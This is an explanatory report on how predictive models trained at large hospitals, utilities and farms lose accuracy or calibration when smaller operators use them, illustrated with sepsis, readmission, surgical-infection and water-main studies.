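# Using models from data-rich operators at data-poor ones without hidden failure

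## What a borrowed model is and how its failures stay hidden

A predictive model is a formula or computer program that uses what an organisation knows about a case to estimate something it doesn't yet know, such as whether a patient will be back in hospital within a month, whether a water main will break this year, or which crop is growing in a field. Developers need many past cases with known answers to build one, so most models come from large hospitals, big utilities and well-instrumented farms. Many of the organisations that use these models are smaller or collect less data.

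The source operator is the data-rich organisation whose records trained the model, and the target operator is the smaller, data-poor one that uses it. A borrowed model is one trained without any of the target operator's own records, whether or not the target operator paid for it. The worry is hidden failure, a loss of accuracy or reliability that doesn't show up in the model's output or the target operator's routine records.

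The three operators in these examples are imaginary but ordinary. A rural hospital with twenty beds uses a readmission score to decide which patients get a nurse's phone call after they go home. One common score, the LACE index, adds points for length of stay, acuity of the admission, comorbidities (the patient's other illnesses) and emergency department visits. At 10 points or more, according to *Heart Failure Readmission Prevention Strategies*, over 25% of patients return within 30 days. A small water utility has 1,000 pipes and money to replace a few dozen, so it ranks them with a model from a big city and replaces the highest-ranked first. A programme for smallholders, who farm a hectare or two each, orders maize seed based on a crop map that labels every field from satellite images. The map's developers trained it on large, well-surveyed farms in another region.

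All three get a plausible number for every case on the first day, but they would get equally plausible numbers if the model were useless there.

This arrangement is common in US hospitals. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 69% of US hospitals used predictive models in 2025, and that 74% of those users had models from their electronic records vendor. The smallest hospitals depend on that vendor most. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) report in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* that half of critical access hospitals (remote US hospitals with fewer than 25 beds) used predictive models in 2024, and that 90% of those users took them from their records vendor. Zionts and Tahir (2026) describe in *Patients Wary of Governments, Companies Pushing AI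 as a Rural Healthcare Solution* a $50 billion federal programme that is about to bring many new AI tools to rural care, with little evidence on whether they improve access or health there.

### How the data can differ

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Here, X stands for the inputs (such as age, pipe material, or the colour of a field in satellite images) and Y for the outcome. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) describes a standard division into three kinds, according to which part of the relation between X and Y stays the same.

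Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs, P(X), changes while P(Y|X), the chance of the outcome given the inputs, stays the same. Suppose the city's network is mostly cast iron and the small utility's is mostly plastic, but a pipe of given material, age and soil breaks equally often in both places. A model that captured this relation exactly would stay accurate at the small utility, but real models only approximate it, and their approximation is worst where the city had few examples, which here means plastic pipes. *Shift Happens* (2021) notes more generally that covariate shift can hurt any classifier short of the best possible one.

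In prevalence shift, by contrast, the outcome becomes more or less common, so P(Y) changes, but P(X|Y) does not. Cases with the outcome look the same as before, and so do cases without it. Suppose maize covers half the fields in the region where the crop map was made and a fifth of the smallholders' fields, and a maize field looks the same from orbit in both regions. The map's probabilities are wrong for the smallholders because the odds of maize before seeing the image have fallen from 1 to 0.25, and the odds for each field should fall by the same factor. A field that the map labels maize with 70% probability has a true probability of about 37%, so it is more likely to be something else.

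Relationship shift, often called "concept shift" in the literature, means that the same inputs lead to a different outcome at the new site because P(Y|X) itself has changed, for reasons other than prevalence alone. For example, the readmission score counts emergency visits. In a city, four visits in half a year may well mean that a patient's illness is out of control. In a town where the emergency department is the only place to see a doctor after five o'clock, they may mean only that the patient had four earaches. *All models are local* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) points out that two hospitals can have similar patients and still differ greatly in workflows, processes and equipment. It argues that a model with inputs about how care is delivered perhaps should not work everywhere, and that a readmission predictor that did equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai would need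 explaining. Relationship shift is the hardest shift to repair because, as *Shift Happens* notes, the relation has changed in an unknown way.

Real transfers usually mix the three. *Validation of a prediction model for postpartum hospital use in geographic contexts*, which tested a US model in more rural settings, says that differences in population, baseline risk and how hospitals deliver care may all undermine a model. The model performed only slightly worse in rural patients, so a shift need not do serious harm, but it is hard to tell which shifts do.

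### Ranking and probabilities

A model can fail in its ranking, in its probabilities, or in both. Discrimination is how well it ranks cases with the outcome above cases without it. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which papers often shorten to AUC. It is the chance that the model gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen pipe that broke than to a randomly chosen pipe that did not. Random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about one in five of the pipes given a 20% probability of breaking will break.

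Suppose the small utility's borrowed model puts its 1,000 pipes into three groups, and the year then turns out as follows.

| Predicted probability of a break | Pipes | Breaks expected | Breaks observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 30 | 19.5 | 30 |
| 25% | 160 | 40 | 0 |
| 5% | 810 | 40.5 | 0 |
| All pipes | 1,000 | 100 | 30 |

The model predicted 100 pipe breaks and 30 occurred, so the ratio of observed to expected outcomes (O/E) is 0.3. But the model gave every pipe that broke a higher risk than every pipe that did not, so its AUROC is 1.

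Whether this is a bad model depends on what the utility does with it. If it can afford to replace 30 pipes and takes the top 30, it could not have chosen better. If it hires repair crews for the expected total, it hires for more than three times the work. And if it copies a rule from the city, such as replacing every pipe above 20%, it digs up 190 pipes, of which 160 would have held. (The reverse also happens. A model that gives every pipe 3% expects exactly 30 breaks, has an O/E ratio of 1, and is no help at all in deciding where to dig.)

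Three further measures give more detail than the O/E ratio, which compares only totals. Let pᵢ be the predicted probability for case i, let yᵢ be 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if not, and let logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds.

The calibration intercept is the number a that best fits

logit P(yᵢ = 1) = a + logit(pᵢ).

The value a is the single shift on the log-odds scale that makes the predictions match the observed total. Ideally, it is 0. It is negative when the predicted risks are too high overall and positive when they are too low. For the pipes, a is about −1.47, which reduces all the predicted odds to a little under a quarter of their original values.

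The calibration slope is the number b in

logit P(yᵢ = 1) = c + b × logit(pᵢ),

where c is free to vary as well. The ideal is 1. Below 1, the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low; above 1, they are too flat. (The pipe example is so clean that b has no finite value: with a perfect ranking, the fit keeps improving as b grows.)

The expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts the predictions into bins and averages the gaps:

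ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / n) × |ōₖ − p̄ₖ|,

where bin k holds nₖ of the n cases, ōₖ is the observed frequency in it and p̄ₖ the mean prediction. Taking the three groups as bins gives 0.03 × 0.35 + 0.16 × 0.25 + 0.81 × 0.05 = 0.091, or about nine percentage points. The result depends on the choice of bins, and with few cases per bin even a perfectly calibrated model will show an ECE above zero by luck, so a small operator should read it with some care.

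The split between ranking and probabilities occurs in practice. *A clinical-deep learning model for prolonged length of stay* describes a model that predicts long hospital stays after a repair of the aorta, the body's main artery. On patients from the hospital that developed it, the intercept was 0.005 and the slope 1.007. At a second hospital the ranking stayed excellent and the slope was 0.859, but the intercept was 1.633. Taken alone, that intercept multiplies the odds by about five, so a patient with a predicted risk of 10% had something like a 36% chance of a long stay. The paper suggests that differences in care pathways, discharge policies and referrals may be the cause. *Preoperative MRI features and clinical factors for predicting early recurrence*, on liver cancer, reports errors in the other direction. Its model ranked patients well at a second centre, but the intercept was negative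 and the slope above 1, so the predicted risks were too high overall and too close together.

Some models perform better at a new site. *Prognostic value of 48-h reassessment of a laboratory-derived frailty index* tested a model for intensive-care patients with sepsis, built on a large public database, at a single hospital and found an AUROC of 0.774, an intercept of 0.109, a slope of 1.273 and an O/E ratio of 1.074. These results are respectable, but the test included only the 328 of 722 patients with complete records, and the paper calls the estimates imprecise.

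### Why a small operator does not notice

All of these measures need outcomes, and a small operator has few. Pick, Neuger and Barclay (2026), in *MBQIP Quality Measures National Annual Report*, report that 414 of 1,241 critical access hospitals had 250 or fewer admissions in 2024. The readmission rate among the hospitals that reported one was 15.0%. At that rate, 250 admissions produce about 37 readmissions a year. *External validation and cross-center transportability of phenotypic age acceleration and laboratory frailty* shows how so few events affect the measures. Researchers took a model of death after surgery from one Chinese centre to another and had 23 deaths to test it on. The calibration slope was 2.61, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 5.13, which is consistent with predictions that are far too extreme, about right, or far too flat.

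Some outcomes also arrive late or never. A pipe that the model ranks as safe may take years to fail, and nobody learns that the crop map mislabelled a field unless someone goes there. A hospital's records can miss patients who are readmitted elsewhere. Turbow, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Care fragmentation and readmission mortality and length of stay*, found that about a quarter of US 30-day readmissions in 2018–2020 were to a different hospital from the first. If that share holds for the rural hospital (it may not), it sees 28 of its 37 readmissions. A model that expected 28 would look perfect in the hospital's own records, with an O/E ratio of 1, but the true ratio would be 1.3. In 2018 and 2019, patients readmitted to a different hospital, whom the first hospital's records would miss, also had 18–20% higher odds of dying during the readmission than those who returned to the first.

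The model's flags can also determine which outcomes anyone records. Suppose the utility sends a crew to the 50 pipes that the model flags, and the crew finds 20 leaks. The 40% hit rate looks good, but no one has checked the other 950 pipes. If those pipes have 5 leaks, the model flagged 80% of all leaks, but if they have 100, it flagged only 17%. The utility's records are identical in both cases. Acting on a flag can also obscure whether it was correct. When the nurse phones a high-risk patient and the patient stays well, the records show a high score and no readmission, whether the call prevented a readmission or the score was a false alarm.

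An analyst could sort out some of this, but small operators seldom have one. Chang and colleagues report that in 2024, 41% of independent hospitals with predictive models had evaluated the accuracy of most or all of them on local data, compared with 76% of hospitals in multi-hospital systems. The figure for independent hospitals had been 44% the year before. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, used the same survey and found that 32.6% of hospitals using models did none of three things for most of their models: check accuracy, check bias, or monitor after launch. The survey more likely overstates than understates how much checking hospitals do, because they reported on themselves, only about half responded, and "evaluated" could mean anything from a proper study to a glance at a dashboard. The Association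 of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025) lists reasons a research team suggested for the lack of testing: cost, too little technical capacity, no financial incentive, underestimation of the harm, and a belief that nobody requires it.

The operator does have the vendor's accuracy figure, but Youssef and colleagues note that a test elsewhere supports claims only about that population, facility and period. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* warns that a model tested on the wrong population can look falsely successful, and cites the sepsis model of Epic, the leading US records vendor, as an example. Part of the problem is that AUROC depends on how varied the cases are. Ranking people who are all rather sick is much harder than ranking a mix of healthy and very sick people, even when each person's risk is the same as before. *Prediction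 of 30-Day Readmission in Hospitalized Older Adults Using Comprehensive Geriatric Assessment* tested the LACE index on older inpatients. Their mean score was 11.1, above the usual cut-off of 10, and the AUROC was 0.59. The cut-off that the study judged best for these patients, 16, identified only 8.6% of those who were readmitted.

Often no good performance figure from elsewhere exists. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* (Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 56 models that clinics had put into use. Developers had assessed calibration for 32% of them, and 27% had been tested on outside data. Evidence for rural places is even scarcer. Of the 14 predictive studies in *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States*, one tested its model in a different location.

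### Why inputs alone cannot reveal relationship shift

The rural hospital has few outcomes to check, but from the first day it knows every patient's age, diagnoses and length of stay. Comparing these inputs with the source operator's data is worthwhile because it can expose covariate shift. But a match doesn't rule out relationship shift, however many records the hospital compares.

The joint distribution of inputs and outcomes is the product of two factors, P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X). Input records are a sample from the first factor, and relationship shift is a change in the second. Suppose the hospitals in two towns discharge identical patients. In one town, a district nurse visits every patient in the first week, and 8% of those with a LACE score of 10 or more are readmitted. In the other there is no nurse, and 25% are readmitted. Because the discharge records and scores match, any test that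 uses only inputs and scores must give the same result for both towns, even though a model whose probabilities are right for one is wrong by a factor of about three for the other.

Even a visible change in the inputs is ambiguous. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) concludes that, under its assumptions, one cannot distinguish prevalence shift from covariate shift using the data alone. If the satellite images show fewer maize-like fields among the smallholders, there may be less maize while each crop looks the same as before (prevalence shift), or there may be a different mix of fields with the same relation between appearance and crop (covariate shift). The programme should lower the map's probabilities in the first case and leave them alone in the second, but it needs knowledge from outside the images to choose. The hospital also needs outside information in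 the example of the two towns. Someone who has heard about the district nurse can suspect that the score is too high there, but to learn by how much, the hospital has to follow up some of its patients and record who came back.

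## What happened when hospital models moved

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better the sooner treatment starts. In 2018 Epic released a model that scores a patient's risk of sepsis from the electronic record, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic built it on more than 400,000 patient encounters (visits or stays) at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, so hospitals outside those systems were using a model built on other hospitals' patients.

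In a 2021 study, researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations there from 2018 and 2019. They measured an AUROC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At a score of 6 or higher, the model raised an alert in 18% of all hospitalisations but still missed 67% of the sepsis cases (1,709 of 2,552). Of the 6,971 hospitalisations with an alert, 843 involved sepsis, so clinicians would have had to evaluate about eight patients to find one case. An alert might have helped in only 183 of those 843 cases, because clinicians had already given antibiotics in time in the rest.

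Nobody could have detected this from the scores, which the software updated every 15 minutes as usual. A research team needed tens of thousands of patient outcomes to detect it.

### What counts as a case

Epic and the Michigan researchers disagreed about what the model should predict. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, describes two problems with how Epic defined sepsis. Epic counted a case as sepsis if the hospital had billed it as sepsis, but billing habits differ between hospitals and even between departments. Epic also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab work. A model built on this definition predicts the sepsis that clinicians recognise, at the time they recognise it, and clinicians miss some cases.

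To identify sepsis, the Michigan team combined surveillance criteria from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention with diagnosis codes, but counted a code only if the patient also had signs of inflammation and organ failure. Singh did not think Epic had miscalculated, but objected that billing codes alone are imprecise and don't identify the sepsis that matters to patients.

The definition of sepsis probably explains some of the gap. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a later test that defined sepsis by diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range. That test also had different patients, so it can't show how much of the gap comes from the definition. The paper's own study isolates the effect of the definition better because it compared the same scores with three standard definitions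 of sepsis. The researchers ran the second version of Epic's model, released in 2022, on 198,494 encounters in the Boston-based Mass General Brigham system. This was a silent trial, in which the software recorded scores for live patients but did not show them to clinicians.

| Definition | Main use | Cases | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Reporting hospital quality to Medicare | 2,366 | 0.94 |
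| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | CDC surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

The model, the patients and their care are the same in every row, but the number of cases varies by a factor of 2.5 and the AUROC by 0.09. A hospital has to use the vendor's definition of a case to compare its own AUROC with the vendor's. Otherwise it may mistake a difference in definition for a failure, or miss a real failure because cases are easier to predict under its own definition.

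### How care gets into the score

The first version of Epic's model used antibiotics as an input. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the score rises, and the model is credited with detecting what the doctor already suspected. Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a test of this in 77,000 adults at the same health system. The model looked accurate when the researchers included predictions made after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis. Dutta and colleagues report that the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly below the 0.5 expected from chance, when only predictions made before treatment were counted.

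Inputs like these make relationship shift likely. An antibiotic order is good evidence of sepsis at a hospital that gives antibiotics only on strong suspicion, but not at one that gives them freely.

The second version seems less dependent on what clinicians already suspect, though the evidence is mixed. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it at four large US health systems. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a body culture or lactate (a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis), the AUROC fell by at most 0.03. Dutta and colleagues found no drop in AUROC under Sepsis-3 when they counted only scores from before the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic. But when they used the first lactate order as the cutoff, the AUROC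 fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

A hospital's care practices also determine whether the model has the data it needs. Epic advises hospitals to disregard the second version's scores in a patient's first hour if no complete blood count, a routine lab test, is available yet. Wong and colleagues found that this applied to 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and 30.1% at the University of Michigan. They attributed the difference to workflow, patient volume and access to a laboratory. A small hospital whose lab closes at night should probably expect a high figure, and the model's AUROC will not reflect it because the researchers had to leave these patients out.

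### Sicker patients are harder to rank

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that published AUROCs for the first version run from 0.47 to 0.83. These match the results of the test restricted to the time before treatment and the test based on diagnosis codes, respectively. Performance also varied within a single study, *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction* (Lyons, Hofford and colleagues, 2023), which compared nine networked hospitals using more than 800,000 encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. According to Malcom's summary, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. Lyons and colleagues suggest that sepsis is hard to distinguish from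 a very sick patient's other problems, and that such models may be most useful at hospitals with less severe cases.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled the nine sites with two other studies and found an average AUROC of 0.65, so Michigan's 0.63 was an ordinary result for this model. The heterogeneity index was 99.7%, meaning that nearly all the variation between results reflected real differences rather than chance.

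Nine hospitals are too few to tell which trait matters, especially since cancer, multiple illnesses and sepsis tend to occur together. Still, the explanation fits what Dutta and colleagues found within one health system. The second version predicted sepsis within the next eight hours with an AUROC of 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Nearly everyone in intensive care is at high risk, which is the same difficulty the LACE index had with older inpatients.

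Case mix can change much more than this. In *Generalizability assessment of AI models across hospitals*, Yang, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested English COVID-19 screening models in Vietnam. The models used blood tests and vital signs, and were trained in Oxford on 114,957 hospital visits from before the pandemic and 701 first-wave visits with a positive test. With the inputs that were also available in Vietnam, the AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.82 at four English hospital trusts, including Oxford in a later wave. In Vietnam, their neural network's AUROC was 0.577 at the Hospital for Tropical Diseases in Ho Chi Minh City and 0.515 at the National Hospital for Tropical Diseases in Hanoi.

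The model's poor performance in Vietnam may not be due to the move from a richer country to a poorer one, because the patients differed in more than nationality. The English patients were a cross-section of people who came to an emergency department, and between 4% and 12% of them had COVID-19. The Vietnamese patients were in intensive care at infectious disease hospitals. Three quarters of them in Ho Chi Minh City and two thirds in Hanoi had COVID-19, and the others typically had some other infection. Yang and colleagues point out that COVID-19 is harder to tell from bacterial pneumonia than from a broken leg. The model might therefore have performed poorly in a London intensive care unit too.

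The researchers could check two other explanations. The Hanoi hospital had confirmed some cases by rapid test or recorded them without naming a test, so the researchers repeated the analysis on patients with a PCR result. The AUROC was 0.492, so the looser case definition did not explain the poor performance. The Vietnamese data also contained some very unlikely values, such as a haemoglobin of 11 grams per litre, which someone may have measured in grams per decilitre and entered without converting. The researchers kept these values because real data have errors, but they did not measure how much the errors worsened performance.

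The model flagged 91% of COVID-19 patients at the Ho Chi Minh City hospital, but it also flagged 86% of patients without the disease. A flag therefore gave staff almost no information, since the study's figures imply that about 76% of flagged patients had COVID-19, compared with 75% of all patients there. The hospital could easily have missed this failure because the 91% and 76% figures look good on their own.

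### Better ranking with worse probabilities

These studies contain little about calibration. The most informative case on that is PERISCOPE, a system that predicts whether a patient will get a bacterial infection within 7 or 30 days of surgery. Van der Meijden, van Boekel and colleagues (2024), in *Development and validation of artificial intelligence models for early detection*, trained its models on 46,770 procedures at Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands. They tested the models on procedures from 2022 and 2023 at Leiden and two other hospitals: Radboud, a Dutch academic centre, and Oost-Limburg in Genk, a non-academic Belgian hospital that does more orthopaedic surgery on healthier patients. They then retrained the models on each hospital's earlier records and repeated the test on the same procedures. The results for infection within 30 days were as follows.

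| Hospital | Infection rate | Model | AUROC | Calibration slope | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leiden | 13.9% | Original | 0.82 | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| Radboud | 14.7% | Borrowed | 0.77 | 0.89 | −0.41 |
| Radboud | 14.7% | Retrained | 0.82 | 0.94 | −0.06 |
| Genk | 3.8% | Borrowed | 0.85 | 1.90 | −1.08 |
| Genk | 3.8% | Retrained | 0.91 | 0.95 | −0.02 |

The borrowed model had a higher AUROC in Genk than at home, but its probabilities were badly off. The calibration intercept of −1.08 by itself cuts the odds to about a third, so a predicted risk of 15% corresponds to about 6%. A much lower infection rate in Genk can't fully explain the error. A pure prevalence shift changes every patient's log-odds by the same amount, which doesn't affect the calibration slope. The slope in Genk was 1.90, whereas a well-calibrated model has a slope of 1.

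Radboud is the more worrying case, I would guess, for anyone hoping to pick a safe source operator by resemblance.

Radboud is an academic centre in the same country as Leiden, with almost the same infection rate, but the borrowed model still ranked its patients less well and overstated their risks. The surgery differed somewhat, as thoracic operations made up 15% of Radboud's procedures and the study lists none at Leiden. The records also differed, since the study gives no ASA scores (the anaesthetist's grade of a patient's general health) for Radboud. Local prescribing may also have contributed, because the researchers counted more than 72 hours of antibiotics as an infection, and they acknowledge that this definition may need adapting to each hospital. After retraining, the only input that was important at all three hospitals was whether the procedure was high-risk.

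Three of the researchers work for Healthplus.ai and hold shares or options in it, an interest they declare.

### What local records added

Epic took a similar approach with the second version of its sepsis model. It replaced the original regression formula with a large set of decision trees, adopted the Sepsis-3 definition, and let each hospital retrain the model on its own past patients instead of relying on one trained elsewhere.

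Wong and colleagues tested the retrained model on 227,091 encounters. Its AUROC was 0.82 at Michigan, 0.85 at Oregon Health & Science University, 0.90 at Emory and 0.92 at MetroHealth, a safety-net hospital in Cleveland. The first version, which ran silently on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84. The algorithm, the definition and the training data all changed at once, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the local records. All four systems retrained the model before switching it on, so the researchers say they cannot comment on how it performs without retraining.

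Even after retraining, the hospitals could not have shared an alert threshold. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set its threshold at 14 and Emory at 37. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed many more cases. Depending on the site, 13% to 26% of patients above the threshold had sepsis. The workload looks worse if one counts individual scores, as a nurse who receives the alerts would. For every score above the threshold that was followed by sepsis within four hours, 23 to 68 were not.

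The probabilities also remained poor. Dutta and colleagues calculated an expected calibration error of 0.05 for the retrained model under Sepsis-3. Only 2.9% of encounters involved sepsis, so the average error was larger than the average risk.

In Vietnam, local records helped less. Yang and colleagues continued training the Oxford neural network on part of the data from Ho Chi Minh City, at most about 730 patients. This raised the AUROC there from 0.577 to 0.707. A model trained from scratch on the same local data reached 0.664, so the English data did help. But neither model came close to the English results, perhaps because there were so few patients to learn from or because the task is harder in an infectious disease hospital.

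The other two studies used data on a different scale. Mass General Brigham retrained Epic's model on about 250,000 encounters. Radboud had 58,575 procedures for retraining and Genk had 69,410, both above the minimum of 10,000 that the PERISCOPE researchers had set.

### Transfers that held up

Chen, Li and Lin (2026) made a much broader comparison in *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*. They searched 296,499 articles for models already approved or in clinical use, and found 171 studies, with 209,772 patients, that reported enough about both patients and performance. When patients came from the same country or city as the model, the models were right 82.9% of the time and clinicians 77.3%. When models were used in a different country or city, they were right 74.1% of the time and clinicians 76.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.45).

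These numbers are consistent with a loss of accuracy in transfer, but they don't measure one. The two groups contain different studies of different models, and a model that moved between two cities in one country could arguably belong in either. A P value of 0.45 also doesn't establish that models and clinicians are equally good elsewhere. Chen and colleagues argue that a model that only matches clinicians can still be useful where specialists are scarce, but they warn that clinicians in such places may be overworked and poorly equipped, and so easier to match.

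Several models have performed well at new sites. Epic also sells a model that predicts unplanned readmissions, the same task as the rural hospital's score. In the meta-analysis of Epic's tools, its pooled AUROC was 0.70 over 145,595 patients, compared with 0.73 in Epic's own test, though results varied considerably between sites and three of the five studies had a significant risk of bias. Sepsis Watch, a model from Duke University Hospital, was tested at four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community system in Ohio. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* reports that the test covered 205,005 encounters, and *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression* describes the model's performance across health systems as strong, but uncommon among such models. A model trained in Singapore to detect diabetic eye disease remained effective in Zambia, according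 to *From theoretical models to practical deployment*.

The readmission model lost only a little accuracy on average, even though readmission depends heavily on local care. The successes were therefore not limited to models whose inputs depend little on local care, such as photographs of the eye. There are too few well-documented transfers to support a rule about which models transfer well.

### How much of this concerns small hospitals

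Very little of the evidence comes from small hospitals with little data. Michigan Medicine, the four systems in the test of Epic's second version and the three PERISCOPE hospitals are all large, and the Vietnamese hospitals are specialist referral centres. Summa Health is a community system, but it had more than 200,000 emergency encounters to study. Chen and colleagues found no studies from low-income countries, and in China and the United States the patients came mostly from wealthier regions or cities. Testing is patchy regardless of hospital size. *Before Sepsis Strikes* (Alghoul, Alabid and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of models for infections and other complications after abdominal surgery. Fifteen tested the main model on a later period, at another centre or through independent investigators, and nine reported calibration.

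The most direct evidence comes from two critical access hospitals that belong to Mass General Brigham. Dutta and colleagues report 11,215 encounters there, of which 102 involved sepsis under Sepsis-3. The AUROC was 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 0.92), about the same as at the system's academic centres. This is encouraging and agrees with Lyons and colleagues' suggestion that sepsis models may suit hospitals with less severe cases. But the model was trained on records from the two hospitals' own health system, and an independent rural hospital would not have such a model.

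Even a model that ranks patients well would also give a small hospital many false alarms. Sepsis occurred in 0.9% of encounters at the two critical access hospitals. At MetroHealth, the model caught 60% of sepsis cases and correctly left 96% of the other patients unflagged. If it did as well at the critical access hospitals, only about 12% of flagged patients, or one in eight, would have sepsis, the same share as Michigan got from the first version.

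Such a hospital can hardly retrain a model on its own. One of those two hospitals would need about 20 years to collect the 250,000 encounters that the whole system gathered in five months.

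## What happened when water and power utility models moved

A pipe-break model estimates how likely each pipe in a water network is to break within a set period, usually one to five years. Its inputs come mostly from the utility's own pipe register: length, diameter, material, year of installation and earlier breaks. *Using Machine Learning to Assess the Risk of and Prevent Water Main Breaks* (Kumar, Vanderveld and colleagues, 2018) ranked the mains of Syracuse, New York, by their risk of breaking from 2016 to 2018. By the end of 2017, 33 breaks had occurred on the 52 riskiest mains.

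A much simpler rule, ranking mains by past breaks alone, also did quite well in Syracuse. 48% of the mains at the top of that list broke within three years, compared with 10% when mains were ranked by age and 8% when they were picked at random. A utility with no break records can neither use this rule nor train a model.

Small utilities have few breaks to record. *Practical Application of Machine Learning to Water Pipe Failure Prediction* (Laven, 2024) collected records from utilities in four countries and found no break in 99.1% of pipe-years (one pipe observed for one year). At that rate, a utility with 1,000 pipes has about nine broken pipes a year. Records also tend to start late. Toronto's begin in 1959 and Singapore's in 2010, but some pipes in the study date from the 1800s, so a pipe with no recorded breaks may have broken several times before records began. Utilities also often replace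 their worst pipes early, which makes the old pipes still in the ground look sturdier than old pipes in general.

### Nine Norwegian utilities

Daulat, Rokstad and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the generalizability and transferability of water distribution deterioration models*, asked whether small utilities could use other utilities' data and models. An earlier abstract from the same project, *One model fits all* (2022), describes the nine Norwegian utilities in the study as small to medium-sized. The evidence therefore comes from operators similar to the data-poor ones this report is about, which is not true of most of the hospital studies.

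The researchers used random survival forests, which grow many decision trees on random samples of the pipes and average their estimates of how long a pipe with given traits will last. The method suits pipes because most of them don't break during the recorded period. A model that predicts age at first break would have to leave those pipes out, but a survival forest can use the fact that a pipe lasted at least 30 years, for example.

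Daulat and colleagues trained nine models each on a single utility's records and nine each on the pooled records of several utilities. They then tested the pooled models and three of the single-utility models on utilities that had contributed no training data. The pooled models predicted pipe breaks at these utilities with what the researchers call sufficient accuracy. The single-utility models were less dependable, but one trained on large, informative records from a representative utility could match the pooled models. Laven reports the study's concordance index as 0.80 for the pooled model and 0.82 for the single-utility model. This index is the share of pipe pairs that a model ranks in the correct order of failure, so 0.5 is chance, as with AUROC.

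The advice to find a representative source is hard to follow. Pipes of similar material and age don't necessarily fail alike, and the hospitals in Leiden and Radboud also looked like a good match. Daulat and colleagues also found that pipes with previous breaks behave very differently from pipes without them, so a utility whose records start late will class some of its worst pipes as never having broken.

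### Six utilities in four countries

Laven's networks were more varied. Three were in Ontario, and there was one each in the United States, the Netherlands and Singapore, with over ten million pipe-years between them. The model predicts whether a pipe will break in the next five years, using gradient-boosted trees, in which each decision tree corrects the errors of the trees before it. Laven ran a leave-one-site-out test, training on five utilities and testing on the sixth, and repeated this until every utility had been left out once. The test years were always later than the training years.

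| Training records | AUROC, raw records | AUROC, after preprocessing | Lift at 10%, after preprocessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The utility's own | 0.870 | 0.871 | 5.0 |
| All six utilities | 0.885 | 0.889 | 5.8 |
| The other five only | 0.782 | 0.863 | 5.1 |

Lift compares the model's choice with a random one. A lift of 5.1 at 10% means the top tenth of the list contained 51% of the pipes that later broke.

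On raw records, the borrowed model was clearly worse than a utility's own. Much of the gap came from differences in record-keeping. The American utility's figures were in inches and feet and the others' were metric, while cast iron appeared as "CI", "Gietijzer" and "GG", among other names. Laven's preprocessing infers the units and replaces each label with the average diameter, length, installation year and break frequency of the pipes that carry it at that utility. A Dutch label for cast iron that was absent from the training data then gets values similar to those for cast iron elsewhere. This step raised the borrowed model's AUROC from 0.782 to 0.863 and barely changed those of the other two models.

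But one of those averages is break frequency, so the preprocessing needs the target utility's own break records. The model also uses counts of each pipe's breaks over the previous one, three and five years. An earlier experiment in the thesis is closer to the situation of a utility that never kept such records. Its inputs did not include past breaks, and Laven had cleaned the data by hand. Borrowed models averaged an AUROC of 0.810 in that experiment, compared with 0.862 for models trained on each utility's own records, and the utility's own model did better at all six utilities. The difference is meaningful, but a model with an AUROC of 0.81 still ranks pipes usefully.

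The headline AUROC of 0.863 somewhat overstates the borrowed model's performance for another reason. Within single utilities, its AUROC ranged from 0.796 in Toronto and Singapore to 0.880 at the Dutch utility, and averaged 0.837 across the six. The overall figure is probably higher because it also counts ranking Toronto's pipes, which break often, above Singapore's, which seldom break, and that ranking is of no use to either city.

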